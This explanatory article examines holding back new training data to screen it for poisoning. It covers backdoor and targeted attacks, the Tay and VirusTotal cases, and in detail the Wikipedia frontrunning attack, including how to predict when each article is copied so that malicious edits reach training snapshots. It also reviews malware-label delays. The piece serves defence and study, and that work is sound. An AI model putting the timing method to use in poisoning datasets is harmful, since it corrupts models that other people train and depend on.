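# Holding back new training data to screen it for poisoning

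## What does it mean to hold training data back, and what is it meant to stop?

Holding back new training data is a defence against data poisoning, in which someone adds, changes or removes training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Operators use it for machine-learning models that they retrain on new data. The operator first keeps new examples in a separate store, called the staging area, for a time called the holding period. During this period the operator tests the examples, which is called screening, or waits for outside evidence about them, and only then admits them to the training set.

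Researchers have mostly studied the two parts of this defence separately, either testing screening methods on data that was not held back or studying delays without screening.

### How outsiders come to influence a model

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. The training set of a spam filter, for instance, is a collection of emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Anyone who can add emails to the training set or change their labels therefore has some influence over which emails the filter later lets through.

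Spammers change their wording and malware authors write new programs. This is called concept drift, and it makes older training data less useful, so an operator can't check one set of examples by hand and keep using it indefinitely. Operators usually respond by retraining the model periodically. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works at Meta. The system logs each prediction together with the input values behind it. Every few hours or days, depending on the model, a job retrains the model on the latest partition of that log, which is the block of records from one period, such as a day. The job sets aside a small part of the records to test the new version, which replaces the old one if it does well.

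In online learning, each example updates the model as it arrives, instead of waiting for a batch. In the setting that *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) calls fully online, the model is also in use throughout, so a bad example can do harm from the next prediction onwards. Periodic retraining leaves some hours or days between collection and training, which an operator can extend into a holding period. An online learner has no such gap unless somebody builds one. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) examines a common defence, a filter that screens each example on arrival, with no holding period. Examples that fall inside a set of acceptable values update the model, and the filter drops the rest.

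Attackers have already used both routes. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists three cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, updated it in real time from its conversations, and took it down after less than 24 hours because users had poisoned it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to corrupt its spam classifier, so that other malicious emails would get through. And someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the malware service VirusTotal to misclassify that family. In all three cases the attackers made their material after the model's release and counted on the operator to keep updating it. NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, but a model that updates itself on whatever the public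 sends in gives attackers that control. Because Tay was online for less than a day by NIST's account, a one-day holding period would have kept all of its conversations out of its updates.

### Three aims of poisoning

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants.

An attacker who wants to do general damage tries to make the model wrong as often as possible. In the survey's example, the attacker adds bad examples to the training data of a classifier that sorts images of street signs. These shift the boundary between two kinds of sign until the model mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs.

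In a targeted attack, the model fails only on inputs the attacker chose. Isaac and Reno (2023), in *AI Product Security*, give the example of a face-recognition system. The attacker adds pictures of one person's face to the training data under another person's name, and the system then unlocks the second person's phone for the first person.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally. Cinà and colleagues report an attack on face recognition in which the trigger was an image filter that adds a smile. The model learned from poisoned training pictures to associate the filter with an authorised user, so an attacker could later pass as that user by applying the same filter.

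Poisoning that causes general damage usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary tests, as NIST points out, so even a routine quality check has a fair chance of catching it. A targeted attack or a backdoor barely changes that accuracy, so a model can pass its regular tests and be deployed with either one. Holding data back only to run those tests therefore does little to stop these attacks.

### One batch, from arrival to admission

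A company that retrains a malware detector every week might receive thousands of new files a day from sources it doesn't control. Some come from its users, and it downloads others, already labelled, from an outside service. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives VirusTotal as an example of such a service.

Each file gets a timestamp when it arrives. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, call this the file's birth date and define it as the moment the example becomes available for collection. It can be the actual creation time of a user's record, the upload date on a third-party site, or the time the collector first saw the example. Their analysis assumes that the attacker cannot set the date directly, so someone who begins an attack in May cannot produce an example dated March. The attacker can still choose when to submit, and can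 give a clean example a later date by blocking its original upload and inserting it again afterwards. The assumption is safest for the first-seen date because the collector's own clock records it, whereas an uploader could falsify a date they supply.

The file then goes into the staging area, where no training job reads it. The staging area needs its own protection, because an attacker who can alter files after they pass the tests does not need to fool the tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies of the United States, Britain and New Zealand, recommends digitally signing the dataset at intake and, where feasible, using a signed database that accepts additions but no silent changes. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the agencies recommend that the operator abort the run and audit the data.

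Next come the tests. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) separates single-batch validation, which checks that a batch has the expected shape, from inter-batch validation, which compares it with other batches. Shankar and colleagues give a simple rule of the comparative kind. Let $Q(t)$ be some measured property of day $t$'s batch, such as the share of files with the label "malicious", and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that property over the seven days before. The batch passes if

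$$\left|\,Q(t)-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}Q(t-i)\,\right|\;\le\; z\,\sigma ,$$

where the operator chooses $z$. Suppose the share has averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and $z$ is 3. Then a batch passes with any share between 34% and 46%.

To screen a new batch, the operator needs a reference set, a smaller collection of trusted examples from elsewhere. Training a trial model on the batch and testing it on records set aside from the same batch fails even against accidental corruption. Shankar and colleagues explain that if a logging fault has corrupted the batch, it has probably corrupted the set-aside records too, so the retrained model passes the check and then does badly in production. The same reasoning applies to poison. Most defences in the literature assume that a reference set exists, according to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), which also reports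 that their performance is sensitive to how clean the set is.

At the end of the holding period, the operator admits the batch, rejects it, or holds it longer because many tests can raise a suspicion without settling it. Isaac and Reno recommend monitoring how the examples divide among the classes, but they concede that a shift may be natural drift and that the test may not distinguish drift from an attack. The test can still prompt someone to investigate. The agencies' joint guidance gives a rule of thumb that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable against an attacker in a hurry, but a patient attacker can read the guidance and poison the data gradually.

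Shankar and colleagues point out that models go stale if an operator blocks new data too often and break if the operator blocks it too rarely. An earlier rule at Meta alerted the engineer on call whenever the share of non-missing values for an input dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Their study dealt with accidental faults and tested screening without a fixed wait, but an operator who screens for poison faces the same choice of threshold.

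### What the wait supplies

A holding period can do three different jobs, and they call for different lengths of time.

Holding data back can give the operator time to run tests. Some tests are quick, like the seven-day comparison above, and others are slow. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes a slow one, a spam-filter defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures each email's effect on training and discards emails that do large harm. A hold for this purpose needs to last only as long as the computation.

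A hold can also give outside evidence time to arrive. Its length then depends on the detection time, which is the interval between a malicious change and its discovery by moderators, vendors or tests. Accidental logging faults at Meta show the same problem. Engineers there often need longer to find and fix a fault than the model needs to reach its next retraining, so the model trains on bad data that somebody would have identified a little later. A hold longer than the usual repair time would keep out most of those data without a better test. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply similar reasoning to malicious edits on Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text at known times. They advise freezing content long enough for edits to be reviewed before the snapshot is released.

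Waiting brings in new evidence only if the operator fetches the page or label again and compares it with the stored copy, because that copy doesn't change when a moderator reverts the original page or a vendor corrects a label. Someone outside must also be making those corrections. The agencies concede that their advice relies on trusted curators who can detect malicious edits, that pages from a general web crawl have no such curators, and that subtle edits may look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a machine. Waiting for better labels doesn't help against what researchers call a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example is correctly labeled and the harm lies in its content.

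Finally, a hold forces the attacker to act earlier. With a holding period of 30 days, a model that trains on 1 June uses no data that arrived after 2 May. Wang and Feizi call the time between the start of an attack and the end of data collection its earliness. They prefer this to the usual measure, the number of poisoned examples, because an attacker can often post a thousand more examples easily but cannot make them arrive earlier. How much a hold hinders the attacker depends on the material. If the operator reads a web page again at the end of the hold, the attacker must keep control of that page for all 30 days, whereas an attacker who has sent an email only has to wait.

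Holding data back only postpones the poison if nobody learns anything about the data during the delay. With a 30-day hold, an example that arrives on 20 May misses the June model but becomes eligible on 19 June, exactly as harmful as before. The delay helps if the attacker needed the effect by a certain date. Otherwise, it mainly makes the model 30 days more out of date.

### Defences that let the data in

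Cinà and colleagues divide defences against poisoning into six families. Holding data back to screen it belongs to the family they call training data sanitization, which removes suspect examples before training. Sanitization relies on the plausible idea that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, but the difference may be too small to find. NIST reports that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

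Robust training does not depend on finding the poison. The operator trains on everything and limits how much any part of the data can matter, for example by splitting the training set into many small subsets, training a model on each and letting the models vote. An attacker then has to corrupt many subsets to change the outcome. This protection usually holds only up to some number of poisoned examples, which Wang and Feizi note can be 0.1% of the dataset or less. Their own defence is also a form of robust training, although it uses time-stamps. It holds no data back, but trains models on different periods and lets them vote, so that an attack confined to a few periods reaches only some of the models. The boundary between robust training and sanitization is not always clear. For example, NIST classifies Reject On Negative Impact as sanitization, while Cinà and colleagues discuss it under robust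 training.

Other methods repair a model after someone has found a backdoor. The operator can prune the affected parts of the network, fine-tune the model on clean data or retrain it. Repair can help where screening has failed, but it starts only when someone notices the problem, and the model stays in use until then. The damage also continues after the bad data stop. Shankar and colleagues imagine a release of the Facebook app in which the sound does not work. The model retrains on the faulty records, and its performance suffers again when engineers fix the sound, because it has adapted to the fault. To undo such damage, the operator has to know which examples to remove. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics that traces an attack back to the training examples responsible. An operator who recorded the origin and arrival time of every batch can then look for other data from the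 same source.

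## Do malicious edits get caught if a snapshot waits?

Wikipedia is a good place to test whether waiting yields useful evidence about training data. Volunteers look for bad edits and undo, or "revert", them. The site publishes the time of every edit, so researchers can measure how long the bad ones last. Model makers also use Wikipedia heavily. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, report that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an early Google language model.

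"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical," a peer-reviewed paper from a 2024 IEEE security conference, introduces an attack called frontrunning. Model makers train on published snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. In frontrunning, an attacker makes a malicious edit just before the snapshot program copies the article. A volunteer may revert the edit ten minutes later, but the snapshot never changes, so everyone who trains on it gets the malicious version.

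Carlini and colleagues used public records to estimate how often frontrunning would work, then calculated how much a delay would help. They did not carry out the attack, hold back a real snapshot, or train a model on one, and they knew of no real case in which anyone had poisoned a dataset of this size.

### Timing an edit

Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will copy a particular article.

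At the time of the study, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Its software sorted the articles by ID number and divided the list into chunks. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying the articles in its own chunk one by one. The whole job took nearly a day, so knowing when it started was not enough to time a malicious edit.

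The order stayed the same, however, and the speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. Let $t_0$ be the start of the coming snapshot and $t_i$ the moment at which a program copies article $i$, and let "prev" mark the same times for the previous snapshot. Then

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}).$$

If the last snapshot began at midnight and a program reached the article at 9:10 a.m., the attacker can expect the program to reach it at about 9:10 next time too. Wikimedia published the start times on a live status page.

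The time at which each article was copied, $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, was not published, but an attacker could work it out from the list of edits. If a snapshot contains an article's Monday edit but lacks its Thursday edit, the program copied the article between those edits. The fixed order in which the program copied articles narrows this range. It copied the lower-numbered articles in a chunk first, so if the snapshot includes an edit to one of those, the program must have copied article $i$ after that edit. Similarly, if the snapshot lacks an edit to a higher-numbered article in the chunk, the program must have copied article $i$ before that edit.

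Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through these ranges for each program. Their estimates of the previous snapshot's times were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Using them to predict the next snapshot's times usually added less than about 30 minutes of error. Snapshots were also getting slightly faster, which pushed the errors in one direction, so an attacker could correct for them. Combining both errors, the researchers assumed an attacker could get within an hour of the true time on average.

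### How long bad edits last

The researchers then measured the detection time, from a malicious edit to its reversion. They collected every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Planting bad edits and waiting would have been the most accurate method, but they considered it unethical. They counted an edit as a reversion if its comment contained any of a fixed list of phrases that editors use when undoing changes, and they assumed that it undid the edit immediately before it.

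| Time since the edit | Share of reverted edits still in place |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

Half of these edits disappeared within five minutes, but those that lasted half an hour usually lasted much longer. The average was 2.5 hours, and the longest-lasting tenth accounted for nearly all of it. If 10% of edits last at least 24 hours, they add at least 2.4 hours to the average.

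These times are probably too short, because if the vandalism came from an older edit, the method measured from a later one. The researchers concede that their list of phrases is also incomplete, since none of them is an active Wikipedia contributor. Editors also revert honest mistakes and changes they disagree with, so the table covers reversions in general, not only attacks. The most serious gap is that the data contain only edits that somebody reverted, so a malicious edit subtle enough to go unnoticed does not appear in the table.

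Carlini and colleagues combined the two measurements to estimate the attack's success rate. An edit fails if it comes too late, after the program has copied the article, or too early, so that someone reverts it first. Suppose the attacker edits each article at its predicted time $\hat t_i$ plus an adjustment $a$, which is the same for all articles. The share of edits that reach the snapshot is then at least

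$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\bigl(1-\mathbb{1}[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\text{low}}]\bigr).$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied article $i$. The first factor is the chance that nobody reverts the edit before the latest time. The second is 0 if the edit comes after the earliest time and 1 otherwise. The best of the adjustments the researchers tried gave 0.065, so they conclude that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles if no other defence blocked the edits.

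This figure is easier to read as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds, which is at least one in fifteen for an average article. Nobody could really edit 6.5% of Wikipedia in a day, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals' IP addresses. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they chose the best adjustment with hindsight. But earlier attacks on uncurated datasets often needed control of only 0.01% of the data.

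Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 editions in other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. They estimated that an attacker could poison between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles, depending on the edition, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict the timing better. The lowest estimates may be misleading. In some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, edits are so rare that the range of possible copying times is very wide, and the formula then gives a low number however easy the attack might be.

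### A hold longer than the detection time

Frontrunning works because the malicious text only has to survive for a few minutes. The remedy is to require an edit to stay in place for a time $d>\Delta$ before it can enter the released snapshot, where $\Delta$ is the time moderators need to find a malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

The first is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker then knows the day of the snapshot but not the hour, and has to keep the malicious text in place all day to be sure of success. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours is present for only 2.5 of the 24 hours in which the program might arrive, so the share of articles protected is

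$$1-\frac{\Delta}{t_n-t_0}=1-\frac{2.5}{24},$$

where $t_n-t_0$ is the length of the whole snapshot. This comes to about 89.5%. English Wikipedia's snapshot already took nearly a day, so a random order would have cost it almost no time. Smaller editions finish sooner and would have to slow down.

The second way is a true holding period. Wikimedia would copy each article as before but keep the copy unpublished for a time $T>\Delta$, while moderators kept reverting bad edits on the live site. It would then apply their reversions to the stored copy and release it. Making a new copy at that point would not work, because an attacker could time an edit to land just before that one too. Wikimedia should also accept changes only from trusted moderators, since an attacker could otherwise use the holding period to delete sound text from the copy or undo a good reversion.

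As the table shows, extending the wait from 5 minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%. The share that survives would fall by a factor of five, to 10%.

A random order leaves about 10.5% of articles exposed, more than the 6.5% that the attack was estimated to reach without any defence, but only because the two figures are calculated differently. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate that counts an edit as a success only if it would have worked under every possible copying time, whereas the 10.5% is a plain average. An attacker who edits an hour ahead is a fairer baseline, since about 32% of reverted edits last that long. A random order cuts this attacker's success rate by about two thirds, as does a one-day hold, which lowers it from 32% to 10%. The fivefold reduction assumes an attacker who can time an edit to within five minutes, which the study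 found no way to do.

Carlini and colleagues call the hold the more comprehensive of the two defences, and this seems right even though the numbers are similar. With a random order, a snapshot can still happen to include an edit one minute after the attacker makes it. A hold gives moderators at least a day to review every edit. However, the 90% figure counts reversions by anyone, while the defence would use only those by trusted moderators. If ordinary volunteers make many of the reversions, a one-day hold would catch less than 90%.

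Detection time also varies between pages. An attacker can choose an article that few people watch, or a language with few moderators, where a day may be too short. Someone who uses many accounts to restore the same edit after each reversion would weaken both defences further. A longer wait also doesn't help with edits too subtle for moderators to recognise as malicious. The conference's reviewers raised a similar point when they asked for more discussion of how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones.

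### How Wikimedia makes its exports now

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the attack and the proposed defences, and the researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its export system, so the procedure described above is partly out of date.

In January 2026 the foundation decided to publish a new set of files, called Dumps 2 during development, alongside the old ones. It also cut the schedule for both from twice a month to once, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker. Users first learned of the change when the 20 January snapshot did not appear. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now recommends the new files and marks the old text exports as deprecated. However, an engineer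 told users that Wikimedia had no plan to remove the job that produces one of the old files, "pages-articles", which contains the text of articles and a few other kinds of page. This file is a natural choice for training text. The engineers did not mention any change to the order in which the job copies pages.

A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances. It also means that a poisoned snapshot remains the newest one for a whole month.

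The new files are instead exported from a central table that is meant to hold every revision of every page. Every edit to a Wikimedia site produces an event, and these events feed the table. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* sets out two checks for revisions that are missing from the table or do not match. A daily job compares the last day's revisions with a copy of Wikipedia's own database, and a monthly job compares the whole history. Wikimedia also publishes a SHA-256 checksum for every file so that users can confirm they have downloaded it intact, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025).

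These checks catch copying errors. They don't catch vandalism, because a malicious edit that the system has copied correctly matches the database perfectly.

Wikimedia appears to have adopted neither of the proposed defences. The engineers' plans for the new exports include no random order and no wait for reversions. In a draft of the service targets on Wikimedia Phabricator, the aim is instead to keep missing events and delay to a minimum. A one-day hold between the table and the published files would still fit the early plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, which allowed up to two days for writing the files.

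The new process might even make frontrunning easier. Under the old one, an attacker had to estimate when a program would reach each article. An export from a single table could instead include everything up to one fixed moment, though the engineers have not said whether it works this way. If it does, and outsiders know the moment, an attacker can edit any article a minute before it without estimating. Randomising the order of the articles would then have no effect on which edits get in, so a hold would be the only defence left of the two.

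### Holding the text back without Wikimedia

A model maker can hold back new edits without Wikimedia's cooperation. One of the new exports contains the full history of each page, so someone who downloads the March file could train on the text as it stood on 1 February and leave out any edit that editors reverted during February. This gives a holding period of a month, but the text is a month older and the download is much larger. The model maker would also have to decide whose reversions to trust.

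Wikimedia's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, gives each revision a score that estimates the probability that someone will revert it. In one example the score is 0.74, so the edit is more likely than not to be reverted. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next revision. The update that added the score to the service's feeds also added information about the editor, such as whether the person has advanced rights on the site (Wikimedia Enterprise, 2023).

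Wikimedia Enterprise calls these data credibility signals, and its *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that they are not filters or verdicts on an edit. Wikimedia does not delay anything on the customer's behalf. One of its Enterprise feeds sends out every change as it happens. A customer who trains on that feed without looking at the scores has no holding period and less protection than the old snapshots gave, because an edit that lasts two minutes would probably have missed a snapshot but always appears in a live feed.

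The scores work better for choosing which edits to hold than for choosing which to reject. An analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator shows that in 2025 Wikimedia staff calculated thresholds for different language editions at a false-positive rate of 15%, using about 3.4 million edits for German Wikipedia. At such a threshold, the score flags roughly one in seven of the edits that nobody later reverts. A model maker who rejected every flagged edit would lose a lot of sound text. If the flagged edits were only held for a few days, most of the sound ones would still get in, and the rest of the text would not have to wait. But the score predicts what Wikipedia's editors will do, so a subtle malicious edit that they would accept should get a low score and not be held.

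### Review before publication

Wikipedia also holds back some edits itself, at an earlier point. On pages with pending-changes protection, anyone can edit, but readers who are not logged in don't see an edit by a new or unregistered user until a reviewer has accepted it. Later edits to the same page wait behind it, whoever makes them. Administrators use this protection mainly on pages that attract vandalism but few edits, according to *Help:Pending changes*. Pending-changes protection is a reduced version of Flagged Revisions, which several other language editions have used more widely.

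A held snapshot is released when the hold ends, even if nobody has looked at some of its edits, whereas a pending change waits until somebody reviews it. Pending changes therefore avoid releasing unreviewed edits on quiet pages, where a malicious edit may take longer to detect than any reasonable hold. But somebody has to review every held edit, including the good ones.

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* followed 17 large Wikipedia editions over time to measure how Flagged Revisions affected the quality of contributions and the level of activity. Critics had argued that review before publication would put off newcomers and burden established members with extra work. The researchers later wrote that the system had substantially reduced visible vandalism "with little evidence of negative trade-offs", according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for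 Wikipedia's volunteers. This is better evidence than the estimates for delayed snapshots because the editions actually used the system.

Flagged Revisions still became less popular. In the later paper reviewed in The Signpost, the researchers blame conflicts with the community's norms, unclear instructions for moderators and a lack of technical support from the Wikimedia Foundation. An operator who wants people to review held training data could face similar problems, even if the review works.

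The study measured what readers see, which may differ from what a model maker downloads. Pending-changes review stores each new edit immediately and controls only which version the website displays. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Content of unaccepted pending revisions show up in RESTBase APIs* (2018), a user's report, describes page previews that showed unaccepted edits to logged-out readers and some vandalism that was briefly visible from Wikipedia's main page. The APIs in the title are interfaces that other software uses to fetch Wikipedia's text. A model maker who wants to benefit from the review therefore has to check that the export or feed delivers the accepted version of each page, not simply the latest one.

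## Do wrong labels correct themselves if samples wait?

On Wikipedia, the later evidence comes from volunteers who undo bad edits. For malware, it comes from antivirus companies, whose updated products may give a different verdict on the same file a month later. A company that trains a malware detector can therefore hold new files back and scan them again before labeling them.

### How a file gets its label

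Nobody can examine thousands of new files a day by hand, so builders of malware detectors often rely on VirusTotal. This service runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus engines (scanning programs from different vendors) and returns each engine's verdict. In an example from *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, 34 of 72 engines flagged a file. VirusTotal does not combine the verdicts into a single answer, so the user has to turn that count into a label.

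Most users do this with a threshold. Let $v_i(d)$ be 1 if engine $i$ flags the file as malicious on day $d$, and 0 if it does not. With $n$ engines and a threshold $t$, the file gets the label "malicious" on day $d$ if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(d)\;\ge\; t ,$$

and the label "harmless" otherwise.

Researchers have not agreed on a value of $t$. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) lists earlier work that required one engine, four engines or half of all engines, and *MH-1M* recommends at least four. A single mistaken engine can mislabel a harmless file if the threshold is low, but raising the threshold misses more malware.

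New malware is difficult at almost any threshold because few engines recognise it yet. Suppose that 2 of 70 engines flag a malicious file on day 0, and 25 flag it on day 30. Under a threshold of 10, the file is "harmless" on day 0 and "malicious" on day 30. A detector trained on day 0 would learn from this file that such programs are safe, whereas a 30-day hold with a new scan at the end would give it the right label. Other thresholds give different results for the same file:

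| Threshold | Label on day 0 (2 flags) | Label on day 30 (25 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious | malicious |
| 4 | harmless | malicious |
| 10 | harmless | malicious |
| 35 (half of the engines) | harmless | harmless |

Holding a file corrects its label only if the count crosses the threshold during the wait. With a threshold of 1, the wait was unnecessary. With a threshold of 35, either the wait was too short or no wait would have helped.

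### A year of daily scans

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, measured how verdicts change over time. They first surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labelling, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those set it at a single engine. In 104 of the 115 papers, verdicts were checked only once. A few others waited before using the labels, from ten days to more than two years. Zhu and colleagues say most of these choices rested on intuition.

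The team then took 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. At least one engine flagged about half of them that day, and no engine flagged the rest. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 396 days, apart from 18 days lost to technical problems, and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines. Because the files were new, the researchers could see how verdicts changed from the first scan onwards.

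A flip is a change in one engine's verdict on one file between consecutive scans. Of about 2.57 million flips, 68% were part of short-lived glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and usually changed it back the next day. Two thirds of all flips followed an update to the engine. In another 15%, the engine's version had not changed, and the researchers could not explain the flip.

To find out how long the verdicts took to settle, they calculated the share of files on which no engine changed its verdict from a given day until the end of the study. On day 50 this share was 9.37%, or 1,352 files. That is exactly the number of files that no engine ever flagged, so every file that was ever flagged had at least one more flip after day 50. The share was still only 9.74% on day 175. It jumped to 20.22% on day 176, but only because one engine, CrowdStrike, had a brief glitch on 3,739 files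 the day before. It did not climb quickly again until about day 350, when there was little time left to observe further flips. These results contradict Kantchelian and colleagues, who had assumed in earlier work on combining verdicts that verdicts become stable four weeks after submission.

The label that a threshold produces is much steadier than the verdicts behind it, because flips by different engines largely cancel out:

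| Threshold | Files whose label changed at least once in 396 days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

The share was below 10% for every threshold from 2 to 31. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold in the stable range and conclude that checking labels over several months helps little. They advise scanning each file on three consecutive days, which is enough to find most of the glitches.

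Stable labels also limit what a holding period can achieve. With a threshold of 2, waiting more than a year could have changed at most 3.1% of the labels. Without a wait, the roughly 7,200 files with no flags on the first day would have entered training as harmless. The published counts imply that between about 250 and 440 of them (3% to 6%) later had at least two flags, if only briefly. Some of these later flags were probably false alarms, and there is no reason to think that any of the files came from someone trying to poison a detector. These percentages still matter for a defence against poisoning, because an attacker can often do harm with a far smaller share of the data.

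The study doesn't give a single waiting time after which a label is safe. The first week had more flips than any other, so it is a poor time to take a label. After that, scanning on three consecutive days at the end of the hold seems more useful than waiting another month, at least for ordinary files.

### Which errors disappear

A stable label can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues tested accuracy on files that were new to VirusTotal but whose true nature they knew. They made 120 of these files by applying two obfuscation tools, which rewrite a program's code to make it hard to analyse, to four known ransomware programs. They ran each file to confirm that it still worked as ransomware. They also made 80 obfuscated copies of two harmless programs in the same way and compiled 156 ordinary harmless programs. They followed all the files, including the ransomware, for 70 to 105 days.

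The engines detected more of the ransomware on the last day than on the first. By then, about three quarters of them caught nearly all the files from one obfuscation tool, but only a quarter caught nearly all the files from the other. So waiting helped with malware that engines had at first missed, but how much it helped depended on the obfuscation tool.

Waiting did little to correct wrong labels on harmless files, for which the results were much the same on the last day as on the first. About 75% of engines wrongly flagged at least some of the obfuscated harmless programs, and about 25% flagged more than 70% of them. No threshold worked well on these files. To make at least 95% of the "malicious" labels correct, the researchers had to set the threshold between 45 and 55, which caught only about half of the ransomware. When the harmless programs were not obfuscated, any threshold from 2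 to 15 worked well.

These test sets are small, and all the malware in them is ransomware, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that a hold would not stop one kind of poisoning. An attacker could submit many harmless but obfuscated programs, which engines would label malicious and would still label malicious three months later. A detector trained on those labels might then block legitimate software that uses the same kind of obfuscation to protect its code.

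Malware labels also seem to last over longer periods. In *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset for studying how Android malware changes over the years, only 24 of 44,383 malware samples from 2013 now count as harmless. Most of the labels may have been right from the start, so the figure doesn't show how often engines correct a false alarm.

*EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark for malware classifiers, built a wait into its labelling. It collected files that users first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024, and retrieved the verdicts again at least 90 days after first doing so. It also required a new scan of every file suspected to be harmless, at least 30 days after the file's first submission. This is a sensible way to find missed malware, but files that already looked malicious got a new scan only if somebody happened to request one, which left the correction of false alarms to chance.

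### A wait without a new scan

Zhu and colleagues requested a scan of every file every day, but most files on VirusTotal are scanned far less often. *A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed*, a much larger study by researchers at Norton and IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, covers 328 million reports on 235 million files from December 2020 to December 2021 (IMDEA Software, 2023). That is about 1.4 reports per file, so at least 60% of the files had only one report in the whole year.

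Salem and colleagues point out that VirusTotal does not regularly rescan the files it stores and instead relies on users to request new scans. An operator who holds a file for 30 days and then downloads its latest report may therefore get the verdicts from day 0. To get newer verdicts, the operator has to request a new scan, which takes time or money on top of the wait. Salem and colleagues note that academic users can make only a limited number of requests per day, which slows the rescanning of large datasets.

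The larger study supports Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that a clean report is weak evidence that a file is safe. Its researchers grouped similar files and found 190,000 files that no engine had flagged, in groups where engines had flagged most of the others. These may be missed malware, though the grouping alone doesn't prove it. The study gives no second estimate of the settling time, because that would require repeated scans of the same files.

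A labelling error can last for years when nobody requests a new scan, as Salem and colleagues found while testing their own detector. They compared two nearly identical Android apps from a published dataset, whose creators had labelled one malicious and the other harmless. Scan reports from 2013 supported both labels. The supposedly harmless app was in fact adware, and 17 engines flagged it when Salem and colleagues had it scanned again in 2018. Engines may have recognised it within weeks or only after years, but nobody can tell which because there were no scans in between.

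Six months later, the number of engines flagging this app had fallen to 10. It would still be labeled malicious under a threshold of 10, but under a threshold of 11 its label would have gone from harmless to malicious and back. A later count isn't always more accurate, partly because VirusTotal adds and removes engines. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compared reports from September and November 2019 and found that VirusTotal had removed engines that had correctly flagged two malicious apps. An operator who stores the full report from each date, not only the count, can tell whether an engine changed its verdict or was removed.

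Results also differ between kinds of file. When Zhu and colleagues followed 2,071 new Android apps for 46 days, about 60% had no flips, compared with 9% of the Windows programs over 396 days, though the shorter period explains some of this difference. Engines also change the names they give to malware families, according to *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry*, so an operator who trains a model to recognise families can't treat an early name as final.

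### Engines that move together

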